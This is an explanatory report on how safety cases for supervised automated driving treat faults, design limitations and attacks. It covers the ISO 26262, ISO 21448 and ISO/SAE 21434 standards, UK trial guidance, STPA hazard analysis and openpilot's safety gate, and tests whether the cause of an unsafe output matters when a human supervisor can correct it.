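# Faults, design limitations and attacks in safety cases for supervised automated driving

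## What a safety case for supervised driving has to show

In supervised automated driving, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and must intervene when needed. Developers test prototypes this way on public roads, and carmakers sell driver-assistance systems that also require human supervision. To show that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Much of the argument may depend on the human correcting the software.

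Suppose a test car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway starts to drift right, towards a van in the next lane. The steering command that caused the drift is an unsafe output, meaning a command from the driving software (or a missing command) that leads to harm if nobody corrects it. A camera may have failed, the software may have misplaced the lane boundary because the paint is worn, or someone may have tampered with the camera's data. The person at the wheel cannot tell which and has no time to find out, but can steer the car back into its lane. If this works every time, a safety case could perhaps cover the drift and its correction and leave the diagnosis for later.

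### Two kinds of supervisor

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), but only the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters here. At Level 2, the software controls speed and steering together while a human driver supervises throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the entire driving task while active, and SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels.

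The levels describe the role that the design gives to each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still, in SAE's terms, the driver. Similarly, a prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during testing, even with a person behind the wheel constantly supervising it. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, points out that an onlooker could learn little about the level of such a car, because a Level 2 vehicle also has a person who watches the automation and is supposed to step in. The difference lies mostly in what the manufacturer intends.

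So the kind of supervision a car gets depends on who the supervisor is as well as on the level of automation. A safety driver is a trained person who supervises a test vehicle from the driver's seat. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), guidance for British test sites, uses this term only for someone with a normal view of the road and conventional controls; a "safety operator" may also be remote, or have only a stop button. A customer driver is an ordinary owner who supervises a driver-assistance system on sale to the public.

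Evidence about safety drivers does not automatically apply to customer drivers, or vice versa. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) for automated vehicle trials strongly recommends that safety drivers have several years' experience with the relevant category of vehicle, and advises against using anyone whose driving history suggests a risk to the public. Safety drivers should know the system's limitations and practise the handover of control. The trial's organisers should guard against fatigue, for instance by capping hours, and should consider a back-up driver. A customer driver gets whatever training comes with the purchase, if any, and after that, as Koopman describes it, learns mainly from how the car behaves. An owner whose car has handled the first hundred red lights correctly will be slower to brake when it misses one. Reaction times measured with safety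 drivers on short, closely managed shifts are therefore probably shorter than those of customer drivers.

The transfer fails in the other direction too. A good record among customer drivers comes from a finished product. A prototype may be a production car with hardware and software added by its developer, and those additions can interfere with the car's original systems. Its unsafe outputs may also be more abrupt. Koopman, who has little confidence in ordinary supervisors, adds that at some point even a professional driver will struggle to compensate for a sudden, dramatic swerve or burst of acceleration. Training helps, but an analyst can't account for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount when moving a result from one setting to the other.

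Trials and private use also differ in where the car is driven. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function, which can include road type, weather, time of day and the presence of certain traffic. A company running a trial chooses its routes and can cancel a session when fog comes in, whereas an owner chooses where to drive and may not know where the ODD ends. Koopman asks how worn lane paint has to be before a camera can no longer track it, and how a driver is supposed to notice when the car reaches paint that worn. He attributes many severe crashes to supervisors who left a Level 2 feature on outside its ODD.

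Some evidence from trials still applies to a commercial product. If a track test shows that pressing the brake pedal cancels the software's commands in a particular model of car, that result holds for whoever presses the pedal, as long as the relevant hardware and software stay the same. But the chance that somebody presses it in time depends on the person and the setting. The bodies that publish guidance on trials are cautious about applying it elsewhere. The Department for Transport's 2023 Code was not written for testing driver-assistance systems, though the department encourages people who test them to consider whether the guidelines are relevant. Zenzic warns that assuring a commercial product is a very different challenge from assuring a trial.

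### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case contains four kinds of material. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the driver will notice the drift in time". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly: test results, analyses, training records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the smaller claims to the larger one. An assumption is something that the argument takes as true without supporting it. For the drifting car, a very small case might look like this:

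1. **Main claim:** on the stated route, in dry daylight, lane drift poses no unreasonable risk while a trained safety driver supervises.
2. **Supporting claim:** the safety driver notices the drift soon enough (evidence: unannounced drifts on a test track, with response times).
3. **Supporting claim:** the car drifts slowly enough to leave time for a correction (evidence: measurements of its sideways movement).
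4. **Supporting claim:** turning the wheel or braking takes control away from the software (evidence: tests of the override).
5. **Assumption:** lines 2 to 4 hold whatever caused the drift.

The override in line 4 is both the driver's act of taking control and the mechanism that makes the act effective. The argument is that harm will be prevented if the driver notices the problem, has enough time to respond and has an effective override. All three conditions must hold on the same occasion, because even an alert driver will hit the van if the override fails. Strong evidence for one condition therefore cannot make up for the failure of another.

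Line 5 is needed because the drifts in the tests may differ from those on the road. Suppose the engineers produced every drift on the test track by feeding the same small error into the lane-detection software. Their results could be accurate and still reveal little about a drift that follows a power failure, or one that an attacker has timed for the moment when the van is alongside. Lines 2 to 4 would then be true of the drifts in the tests, but line 1 could still be false on the road.

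Safety engineers often draw such a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each kind of material its own shape. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones. A circle holds a "solution", which points to an item of evidence. A box with rounded ends holds context, such as the ODD, and an oval with the letter A beside it holds an assumption. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions. A small diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that still lacks support.

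In a GSN drawing of the drifting car, the main claim would be a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it would state the strategy of arguing over noticing, time and control, and would lead to three rectangles, one for each, with a circle of evidence under each rectangle. The assumption about causes would be an oval at the side with nothing beneath it, because GSN treats assumptions as given. A reviewer who doubts the assumption can ask the developer to redraw it as a claim, which would then need evidence. The drawing makes the unsupported assumption easy to spot, but it cannot show whether the evidence elsewhere is good. Zenzic's guidance to reviewers does not require GSN or any other particular method or format.

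### What "acceptably safe" means

No vehicle on a public road is free of risk, so the main claim needs a standard for acceptable risk, and British guidance uses two. In the 2023 Code, the Department for Transport defines safety as "the absence of unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second standard requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) explains that an organisation meets this standard when it has taken every measure to control the risk, except those for which the sacrifice, time and money required would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

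A trial can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose the drifting car already poses a small risk, and a second trained observer would reduce it further for a day's wages. The remaining risk may be reasonable, but the trial falls short of ALARP until the observer is on board. Now suppose that on a busier road the company has done everything practicable and its drivers still miss one drift in ten. The risk is unreasonable even though no practicable measure remains, so the company should test somewhere else.

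ALARP also makes the cause of the drift relevant again, even for a developer who trusts the safety driver completely. A self-check for the camera and a lock on its data connection address different causes, and the developer has to weigh each against its own cost. A strong override lowers the benefit of both, since it already removes some of the risk that they would remove. One of them might then no longer be worth the money. But the developer can only judge this by knowing how well the override works against a failed camera and against tampering, which line 5 assumes.

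Neither standard sets a numerical threshold, so two competent reviewers may disagree about the same trial. They can use the written chain of reasoning in the safety case to find where they disagree.

### Who asks for a safety case

A company needs no permit to run a trial on British roads. The law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to resume control. Under the Department for Transport's Code, the company should also develop a detailed safety case before the trial and publish a shortened version. The Code creates no new legal duty, but failure to follow it may count in a dispute over liability. According to the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the web page that carries the Code, the latest revision, dated 24 June 2026, simplifies and clarifies the requirements for safety drivers.

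The 2023 text of the Code lists what a safety case should contain and states that the list is not exhaustive. The list covers the vehicles and the operational domain, evidence that the activity can be performed safely, driver training, management processes and engagement with the authorities. It does not separate unsafe outputs by cause, though cyber security has its own heading elsewhere in the Code.

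The detailed requirements are in PAS 1881, a specification from BSI, the British standards body. BSI published the current edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), on 16 March 2026 as a full revision. It applies to trials in which a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle continuously monitors the vehicle and can intervene immediately, and it requires those trials to meet both standards, ALARP and no unreasonable risk. It also adds requirements on the robustness and design of override controls, so that a safety case can rely on them in emergencies. Developers must therefore justify line 4 of the drifting car's case rather than assume it.

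In the United States, the corresponding industry guidance is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), or J3018, whose December 2020 edition is still current. It covers prototypes designed for Levels 3 to 5, but not Levels 1 and 2, with a trained test driver in the vehicle. J3018 addresses training and conduct on the road, for example by pairing novice testers with experienced ones and having engineers check that added modules do not disturb the base vehicle. This work can supply evidence for a safety case, but J3018 does not cover how to write one. California now goes further than guidance. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules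 Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that manufacturers must submit an extensive safety case to obtain a permit.

PAS 1881 covers only part of what makes a trial safe. When Fowler wrote the first edition in 2020, she divided the subject into operational safety, which includes the route, other road users and the safety driver, and system safety, which concerns the vehicle and its software. System safety included separate assessments of faults, design limitations and cyber security. The specification relied on the results of those assessments but left others to carry them out. An operational safety case that relies on the safety driver to correct every unsafe output therefore depends on those assessments to identify what the car might do.

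## How standards separate faults, design limitations and attacks

Each of these three assessments has its own international standard. For the drifting car, a failed camera comes under ISO 26262, worn lane paint under ISO 21448 and tampering under ISO/SAE 21434. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three, the last jointly with SAE International. Strictly, they apply only to vehicles in series production, so the developer of a prototype borrows their definitions and methods.

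### Functional faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its first part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), names two causes of such risk, random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, the glossary of the software company's safety analysis tool, explains the main terms, partly in the wording of an older edition of the standard. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a component's life but follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure arises deterministically from development, manufacturing or maintenance.

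Engineers can estimate a rate for random hardware failures, usually in failures per billion hours. If a camera chip fails at a rate of 100 per billion hours, a thousand cars that each drive 500 hours a year should see one such failure in about twenty years. A sign error in the steering software has no comparable rate. All thousand cars have it from the first day, and it takes effect whenever the inputs cause the faulty line of code to run. Developers look for it through reviews and tests, and remove it by changing the design or the process that allowed it.

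Both causes lead to what ISO 26262 calls malfunctioning behaviour, which is a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent". Whether a car is malfunctioning therefore depends on what its designers meant it to do. If they never considered worn lane paint, a car that follows the wrong line on a worn road may be behaving as designed, and so not malfunctioning in this sense.

### Design limitations

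ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that are unsafe even though they have no fault. Its goal is "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and its term for a design limitation is "functional insufficiency". This can be an insufficiency of specification, such as an incomplete rule for following distance that leaves an adaptive cruise control too close to the car in front. It can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on technical capability, such as the range of a sensor.

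A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario, activates it and starts a hazardous reaction. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. In the example of the drifting car, the insufficiency is the software's inability to find faint lines, and the triggering condition is the worn paint. Repainting the road would stop the drift but leave the insufficiency in place. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore classifies performance limitations as a combined cause, partly inside the vehicle and partly outside it.

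Once triggered, the insufficiency produces a wrong output from one element, such as the object detector, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if there is something to hit and nobody prevents the collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) add in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the duration of the error matters. If a detector misses a stopped car in a single camera frame, braking lapses briefly, and the vehicle can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the car, it may be too late to compensate.

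ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer did not intend but could expect. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway feature in a town and the car runs a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the software's behaviour but makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system. In a car with a driver-monitoring camera, the software may steer wrongly under one condition and the camera may miss an inattentive driver under another. These are two separate insufficiencies, and harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver.

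According to the introduction to ISO 21448, functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but they are treated separately because they need different countermeasures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it. Engineers applying ISO 21448 must ask whether the intended functionality is itself safe and whether the technology is good enough to deliver it.

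For automated driving, this is probably the larger task. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving ended during supervised tests. The study attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. A disengagement is not necessarily a near miss, so these shares may not hold for the unsafe outputs that matter most in a safety case.

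### Attacks

The current edition of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021, now under review), describes an attack by its consequence, its cause and the attacker's steps. A damage scenario is an adverse consequence for a road user that involves the vehicle or one of its functions. A threat scenario is a potential cause of that damage, in which somebody compromises an asset, such as the integrity of the camera's data. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that carries out the threat scenario.

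For the drifting car, the damage scenario is a collision with the van, and the threat scenario is that somebody alters the camera images before they reach the driving computer. One attack path might begin in a workshop, where the attacker fits a device to the camera cable. Another might begin with a stolen password for the developer's update server. Both paths lead to the same drift but need different defences.

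The standard calls its method threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). According to SAE International's newsletter, SAE Update (2021), the method is meant to determine how far a threat scenario can affect a road user. The standard's table of contents, as reproduced by the Chinese electronics site EEFocus, starts with identifying assets and threat scenarios and rating the impact, and only then lists analysing the attack paths that could cause it, rating their feasibility and determining the risk.

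This kind of analysis can go out of date even if the car doesn't change. The software vendor itemis gives the example of a newly published vulnerability in a component already in the car. The developer then has to check whether the vulnerability changes an earlier decision about risk, for instance because it makes an attack path easier.

### Errors in AI components

Much of the software that finds lanes and vehicles consists of trained neural networks, for which ISO has published a supplement, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its scope covers unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Output insufficiencies correspond to design limitations and the two kinds of error to functional faults, and none of the three is an attack. The specification may soon change, since a catalogue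 entry shows that ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on errors in AI, whose listed topics include a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Separating errors from root causes is useful because different causes can produce the same error. A flipped bit in memory, a bug in the code that scales the image, or too few worn roads in the training data could each make the lane-finding network place the boundary half a metre too far right, and the steering controller could receive the same number each time.

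It can be hard to say whether part of a trained network is defective or merely not good enough, because problems in the training data can fit either description. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, count biased or incomplete training data among the causes of performance insufficiencies. But people choose that data during development, and a poor choice looks much like a systematic fault. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle for datasets, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Developers trace each safety requirement to matching requirements on the data, and look for gaps in the data that could make the car unsafe.

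### A taxonomy in which an attack is a fault

Computer scientists had a common vocabulary for faults, design limitations and attacks before the car standards treated them separately. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr set it out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). In Törngren and colleagues' summary of its central chain, a fault causes an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. The error may cause a failure, in which the system no longer delivers correct service, and the failure may lead to a hazardous event.

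"Fault" is a much wider word here than in ISO 26262. It covers whatever an investigator judges to have caused the error, and the taxonomy sorts faults by eight attributes:

- whether the fault arises in development or in operation
- whether it lies inside or outside the system
- whether it is natural or human-made
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether the person responsible meant to do harm
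- whether that person acted deliberately
- whether it came from accident or from incompetence
- whether it is permanent or transient

Malice is thus one of eight attributes used to classify faults. A technician might knowingly fit a cheap connector to the camera cable to save money, and a saboteur might fit the same connector in the hope of causing a crash. Both act deliberately, from outside the system, during its operation and on its hardware. The two faults differ only in their aim, and when the connector works loose, the error and the failure are the same. On this view, an attack is a human-made, deliberate and malicious fault. A design limitation is also a fault, usually one introduced during development without malice.

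In the taxonomy, an external attack usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that the attack can exploit. One incident may therefore involve two faults, such as a programmer's mistake and an attacker's message.

The 2004 paper does not really contradict the standards. The standards reflect how the car industry divides up engineering work, and it makes sense to give a cracked solder joint, a sensor with limited range and an intruder to people with different skills. The paper instead describes what happens inside a system. Its chain from fault to error to failure suits a safety case that relies on the supervisor, because the person at the wheel encounters only the failure. But faults also differ in ways that call for caution. A transient fault may vanish before anyone can study it, and an attacker may choose when a malicious one appears. Calling all of these problems "faults"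 does not settle whether such differences change the argument for relying on the supervisor.

### How each standard measures risk and credits the human

In ISO 26262, an analyst rates each hazardous event, which is a hazard combined with a driving situation. The scales, as Abbaspour and colleagues list them, are severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability:

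- **C0:** controllable in general
- **C1:** simply controllable
- **C2:** normally controllable
- **C3:** difficult to control or uncontrollable

Ansys defines controllability as the avoidance of harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Those persons can include the driver of the van as well as the person in the drifting car.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development requirements are, from A (least strict) to D. The official table amounts to adding up the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management) and needs no ASIL. For example, a drift at speed beside other traffic, rated S3 and E4, totals 10 and gets ASIL D if drivers can hardly control it (C3). If they can control it simply (C1), the total is 8 and the level falls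 to B.

Under ISO 26262, an analyst assigns a controllability class to a hazardous event, whatever its cause. A cracked joint and a sign error in the code get the same class if they produce the same drift in the same situation. The standard treats causes within its scope alike in this respect, but this does not justify extending the class to causes outside its scope, such as an attack.

Controllability works differently in ISO 21448. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that the analyst still rates severity, exposure and controllability, but must investigate a hazard's causes whenever severity is above S0 and controllability is above C0. Exposure is not part of this first test. (Abbaspour and colleagues at one point join the two conditions with "or", but their worked example uses "and".) A hazard therefore stays in the analysis even if a driver can normally control it.

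The worked example concerns a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car wrongly locates itself on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature there. In the fault analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2, E2 and C2, which total 6 and give the label QM. They note that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 ratings require a further assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high, so the example illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of how dangerous the feature is. The result of the fault analysis can depend on a single judgement about the driver. It would have been ASIL A if they had chosen C3, on the ground that a driver with hands off the wheel may not know that the car is on the wrong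 road.

Once a hazard is in the ISO 21448 analysis, the developer compares the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. The criterion may be based on a number of incidents per hour, on the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or on experience of what drivers can handle. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which would limit how hard the system may steer. This criterion also relies on the driver to cope with the disturbance, but it states how large the disturbance may be.

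ISO/SAE 21434 defines risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact, with no separate factor for exposure or controllability. An analyst who believes that the driver would correct the drift has to account for this under impact, by arguing that less harm would follow. Feasibility means how easy an attack path is to carry out. itemis describes it as the probability of an attack, but an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to make it.

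A reliable driver can thus lower the ASIL by two levels, but the ISO 21448 analysis is still required and the driver has no fixed effect on the cybersecurity rating. A safety case that takes credit for the driver under one standard must explain why that credit still applies before using it under another.

### Cases on the boundary

While driving, a car can recognise some causes of failure more easily than others. Two identical computers can expose a hardware fault in one of them, because their outputs will differ. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that identical systems cannot expose a functional insufficiency, because they share it. Two differently designed systems may produce different outputs, but the car still cannot determine which is wrong, because it has no correct reference to compare them with. In supervised tests, the human driver provides an approximate reference.

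If a camera works as designed and low sun washes out its image, this is a performance insufficiency triggered by the sun, and ISO 21448 applies. If a bug has disabled the camera's exposure control, the same white image comes from a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. If someone points a laser at the lens, it is an attack. A table in ISO 21448 that assigns causes to standards lists the vehicle's surroundings, including weather, under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The car can at least detect that its image is useless. Törngren and colleagues treat direct sunlight on a camera as a temporary loss of performance, during which the car drives more conservatively. The car could also compare the direction of the glare with the position of the sun, which would help against a careless attacker but not against one who stands in line with the sun.

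In the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch recalls that carefully placed stickers have made a camera-based system read a stop sign as a 70 km/h sign. He describes deliberate manipulation as a source of hazards that cuts across all the others, and says that changes to the physical environment can exploit functional insufficiencies. The weakness in sign recognition therefore falls under ISO 21448, even when someone exploits it deliberately. It is less clear which standard covers the attacker. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse leaves out use with the intention to cause harm. ISO/SAE 21434 would normally cover an attacker, but this one never touches the car's electronics. If a band's fans happened to put their sticker in the same spot, the camera would receive the same image without any attack having taken place.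 Comparing the camera's reading with a map that records a stop sign at the junction could reveal that something is wrong, but not who caused it.

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered images to the training set so that the network learns to ignore a certain lane marking. The attack comes under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers product development and the supply chain as well as cars on the road. The damaged dataset falls within the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, and the car's resulting behaviour is a performance insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 covers. The car has almost no chance of detecting the attack. A self-check that compares the installed network with the released version will pass, because the released version is the poisoned one. An honest labelling mistake could have produced the same network, and only the developer might be able to distinguish the two, using records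 of where each image came from.

ISO 21448 directly covers missing requirements, and one of ISO's examples is an uncommon road sign that nobody included in the specification. But Ansys notes that a failure means not performing a function as required, so that "a failure can result from an incorrect specification". On that reading, a gap in the specification may also fall under ISO 26262. It would be sensible to divide such gaps between the standards according to what is missing. If nobody thought of temporary lane markings at roadworks, the intended functionality is incomplete. If nobody required the steering computer to reject outdated camera data, the gap is in the protection against faults. The car will not detect the problem in either case, because it meets every requirement it has. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that perception software can be wrong about a physical fact, whereas planning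 has no such ground truth, only a policy that somebody considered desirable.

An attacker can exploit a known software defect, such as one that makes a program in the car crash when it receives an overlong message. The defect is a systematic fault, but normal traffic inside the car may never contain such a message, so a developer could reasonably postpone the repair. Once an attacker learns of the defect, it becomes a step on an attack path. ISO 26262 covers the defect and ISO/SAE 21434 covers its exploitation, while the 2004 taxonomy treats them as two faults, one inside the system and one outside. The car may be able to detect a forged message if it checks the origin of each one, and a log of incoming traffic will help investigators later, but the supervisor sees only that the system has stopped working.

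Some Level 2 cars check for hands on the wheel by measuring the force on it, and an owner can defeat this check by hanging a weight there. The car cannot tell a steady weight from a steady hand by force alone, though a camera pointed at the driver might. The weight causes no unsafe output itself, but it disables the check on whether somebody is ready to correct one. ISO 26262 is of little help because nothing has failed. ISO 21448 covers a driver who falls asleep and a monitoring camera that misses it, but excludes intentional alterations and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. ISO/SAE 21434 would apply if the owner fitted a device that sent false signals to the car's computers, but a weight on the wheel hardly exploits a security vulnerability. The case could therefore fall outside all three standards, although it bears directly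 on supervised driving.

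## The argument that the cause does not matter

A developer who can't decide whether a sticker on a stop sign is a design limitation or an attack may hope to avoid the question. If the safety driver brakes for the junction either way, the answer doesn't affect anyone's safety that day. The same reasoning could support a general principle that a safety case need not identify what causes unsafe outputs, as long as the supervisor can correct every one. For the drifting car, this principle would provide a reason for line 5 of the safety case, the unsupported assumption that the evidence holds whatever caused the drift.

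### Six premises

Stated carefully, the argument rests on six premises, and each must hold for every unsafe output:

1. **Few actuators:** the output can reach the road only through the steering, the brakes or the motor.
2. **Limited size:** an output limit restricts how strongly or quickly the output can move the car. The limit must work outside the driving software, so that an error in the software cannot remove it.
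3. **Noticing:** the supervisor notices that something is wrong.
4. **Time:** enough of the time to hazard is left for a response. The time to hazard runs from the start of the unsafe output to the moment when nobody can avoid harm any longer.
5. **Override:** the supervisor's action takes control away from the software.
6. **Right response:** what the supervisor does next makes the situation safe.

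If all six premises hold for every source of unsafe output, no unsafe output causes harm, so the source does not affect the outcome. The argument is valid, so a critic has to find a premise that fails for at least one source.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the first premise. Driving software can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list, but a car can only turn, slow down or speed up. If a flipped bit and a gap in the training data misplace the lane boundary by the same distance, the steering controller turns the wheels by the same angle. The car's path then depends on that angle, the speed and the road surface. In statistical terms, harm is conditionally independent of the cause, given the output and the traffic around the car.

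This independence is almost a law of physics for the car's movement, but it is less certain for premises 3 to 6, because a cause can have more than one effect. A power failure that starts the drift might also switch off the warning chime, and the supervisor would then notice the drift later than if worn paint had caused it. The argument therefore holds only if the cause affects the outcome through the output alone.

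The main role of premise 2 is to support premise 4. A car that drifts sideways at half a metre per second takes two seconds to cover the last metre to the van, and a limit that halves that speed doubles the time. Premise 6 is easier to overlook, but a driver who has control may not use it well. A driver who notices in time that the car is pulling to the right, and whose override works, might still brake hard with a lorry close behind or turn the wheel so far left that the car crosses the verge.

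### Support from hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for complex systems that rely heavily on software, deals with unsafe commands first and their causes afterwards. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and then draws a control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain why the system might issue such a command.

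An STPA hazard is a state of the whole system, and in the STPA handbook Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a cause in its description. "The car leaves its lane" would qualify as a hazard, but "the camera fails" would not, because a camera failure is only one possible cause of leaving the lane. They want the description to be general enough not to distinguish between technical failures, design errors, flawed requirements and human procedures.

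A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the handbook describes these categories as provably complete. For the steering software of the drifting car, they would include the following cases:

- **Missing:** the software gives no steering command in a bend.
- **Harmful:** it steers right while the van is alongside.
- **Badly timed:** it steers back towards the middle of the lane too late.
- **Wrong duration:** it keeps turning after a lane change is complete.

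The analyst can write this list without knowing anything about cameras, lane paint or intruders. The handbook gives the example of an aircraft computer that should apply the brakes automatically after landing but fails to because it still registers the aircraft as airborne. The wheels may be aquaplaning on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a software filter may be delaying the speed signal, a wheel speed sensor may have failed, or an attacker may be sending a false speed. The first two causes resemble design limitations, the third is a fault and the fourth is an attack, but all four could lead to the same unsafe control action.

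The analysis considers attackers only at its last step. The control structure and the list of unsafe control actions are the same for safety and security. When looking for causes, the analyst also asks how an adversary could introduce a flaw into the control software, or forge, alter or block its commands and feedback. STPA-Sec, the security extension of the method, follows the same order. *SAFE and Secure* describes a separate method that does too. That method combines a model of the adversary with categories of faults, and separates the immediate effect of an error on a component from its cause.

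In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle under development at Continental, the car parts supplier. They found 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, or nearly five scenarios per action. Some of the scenarios involved no component failure. The study also lists 176 hazards, although the handbook suggests combining hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. One published example, that the vehicle lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value, includes a cause in the hazard. Including causes made the list of hazards long, even though the list of commands was short.

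STPA supports the rest of the argument less. The Continental vehicle had no human supervisor, and in the handbook Leveson and Thomas reject the idea that a human response makes an unsafe command acceptable. They consider the case in which the aircraft's computer brakes during take-off and the pilots switch it off at once. The analyst must still record the command as unsafe, because on another day the pilots might react too late or the switch might not work. STPA is a worst-case method and is not meant to estimate how likely the pilots are to succeed. For the same reason, an analyst must include an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists.

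The handbook treats the pilots as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. They might leave a misbehaving computer switched on because their procedures did not include switching it off. In a supervised car, the corresponding unsafe action would be that the safety driver does not take the wheel when the car drifts. The analyst would have to look for causes, such as fatigue or a misleading display. Some hazards also arise without any unsafe command, as when a failed valve applies the brakes. The six premises concern only what the driving software commands, so they do not cover these hazards.

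The fourth step is also hard to skip, because an engineer who wants to prevent bad feedback needs to know why it is bad. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, teaches the same four steps in the same order but focuses on a more formal way to build the scenarios. He does this partly to help newcomers who get stuck at this point and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. STPA thus supports listing unsafe outputs without regard to cause, but it gives no reason to think that a supervisor will handle them equally well whatever the cause.

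### A gate that ignores the cause

A stronger precedent for relying on the supervisor comes from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with automated lane centring. Owners install it in their own cars, where it replaces the built-in versions of these features. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, its maker comma.ai sets out three principles:

- The driver must always be paying attention.
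- The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately.
- The vehicle must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely.

A camera that watches the driver and a detector for hands on the wheel support the first principle. A separate device called the panda enforces the second. Every command from the computer that runs the driving software must pass through the panda to reach the car's CAN bus, the network that links the car's own control units. A variable in the panda's software, "controls_allowed", determines whether commands can pass. Turning on cruise control allows them, and cancelling it blocks them. Pressing the brake pedal must always block them at once. In the standard version, pressing the accelerator also blocks them, but a setting can change this because GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both let the driver accelerate while they stay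 engaged.

For the third principle, openpilot uses only the messages that the car's manufacturer designed for driver assistance and keeps their values within the manufacturer's range, so it benefits from whatever protection the car already has. The panda adds its own limits, which comma.ai wrote after deliberately injecting commands in tests.

The panda's safety code is small enough to test far more thoroughly than a neural network. According to *opendbc*, the project that contains this code, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until someone selects a safety mode. The developers run automated tests for every supported car variant, and these tests must run every line of the safety code.

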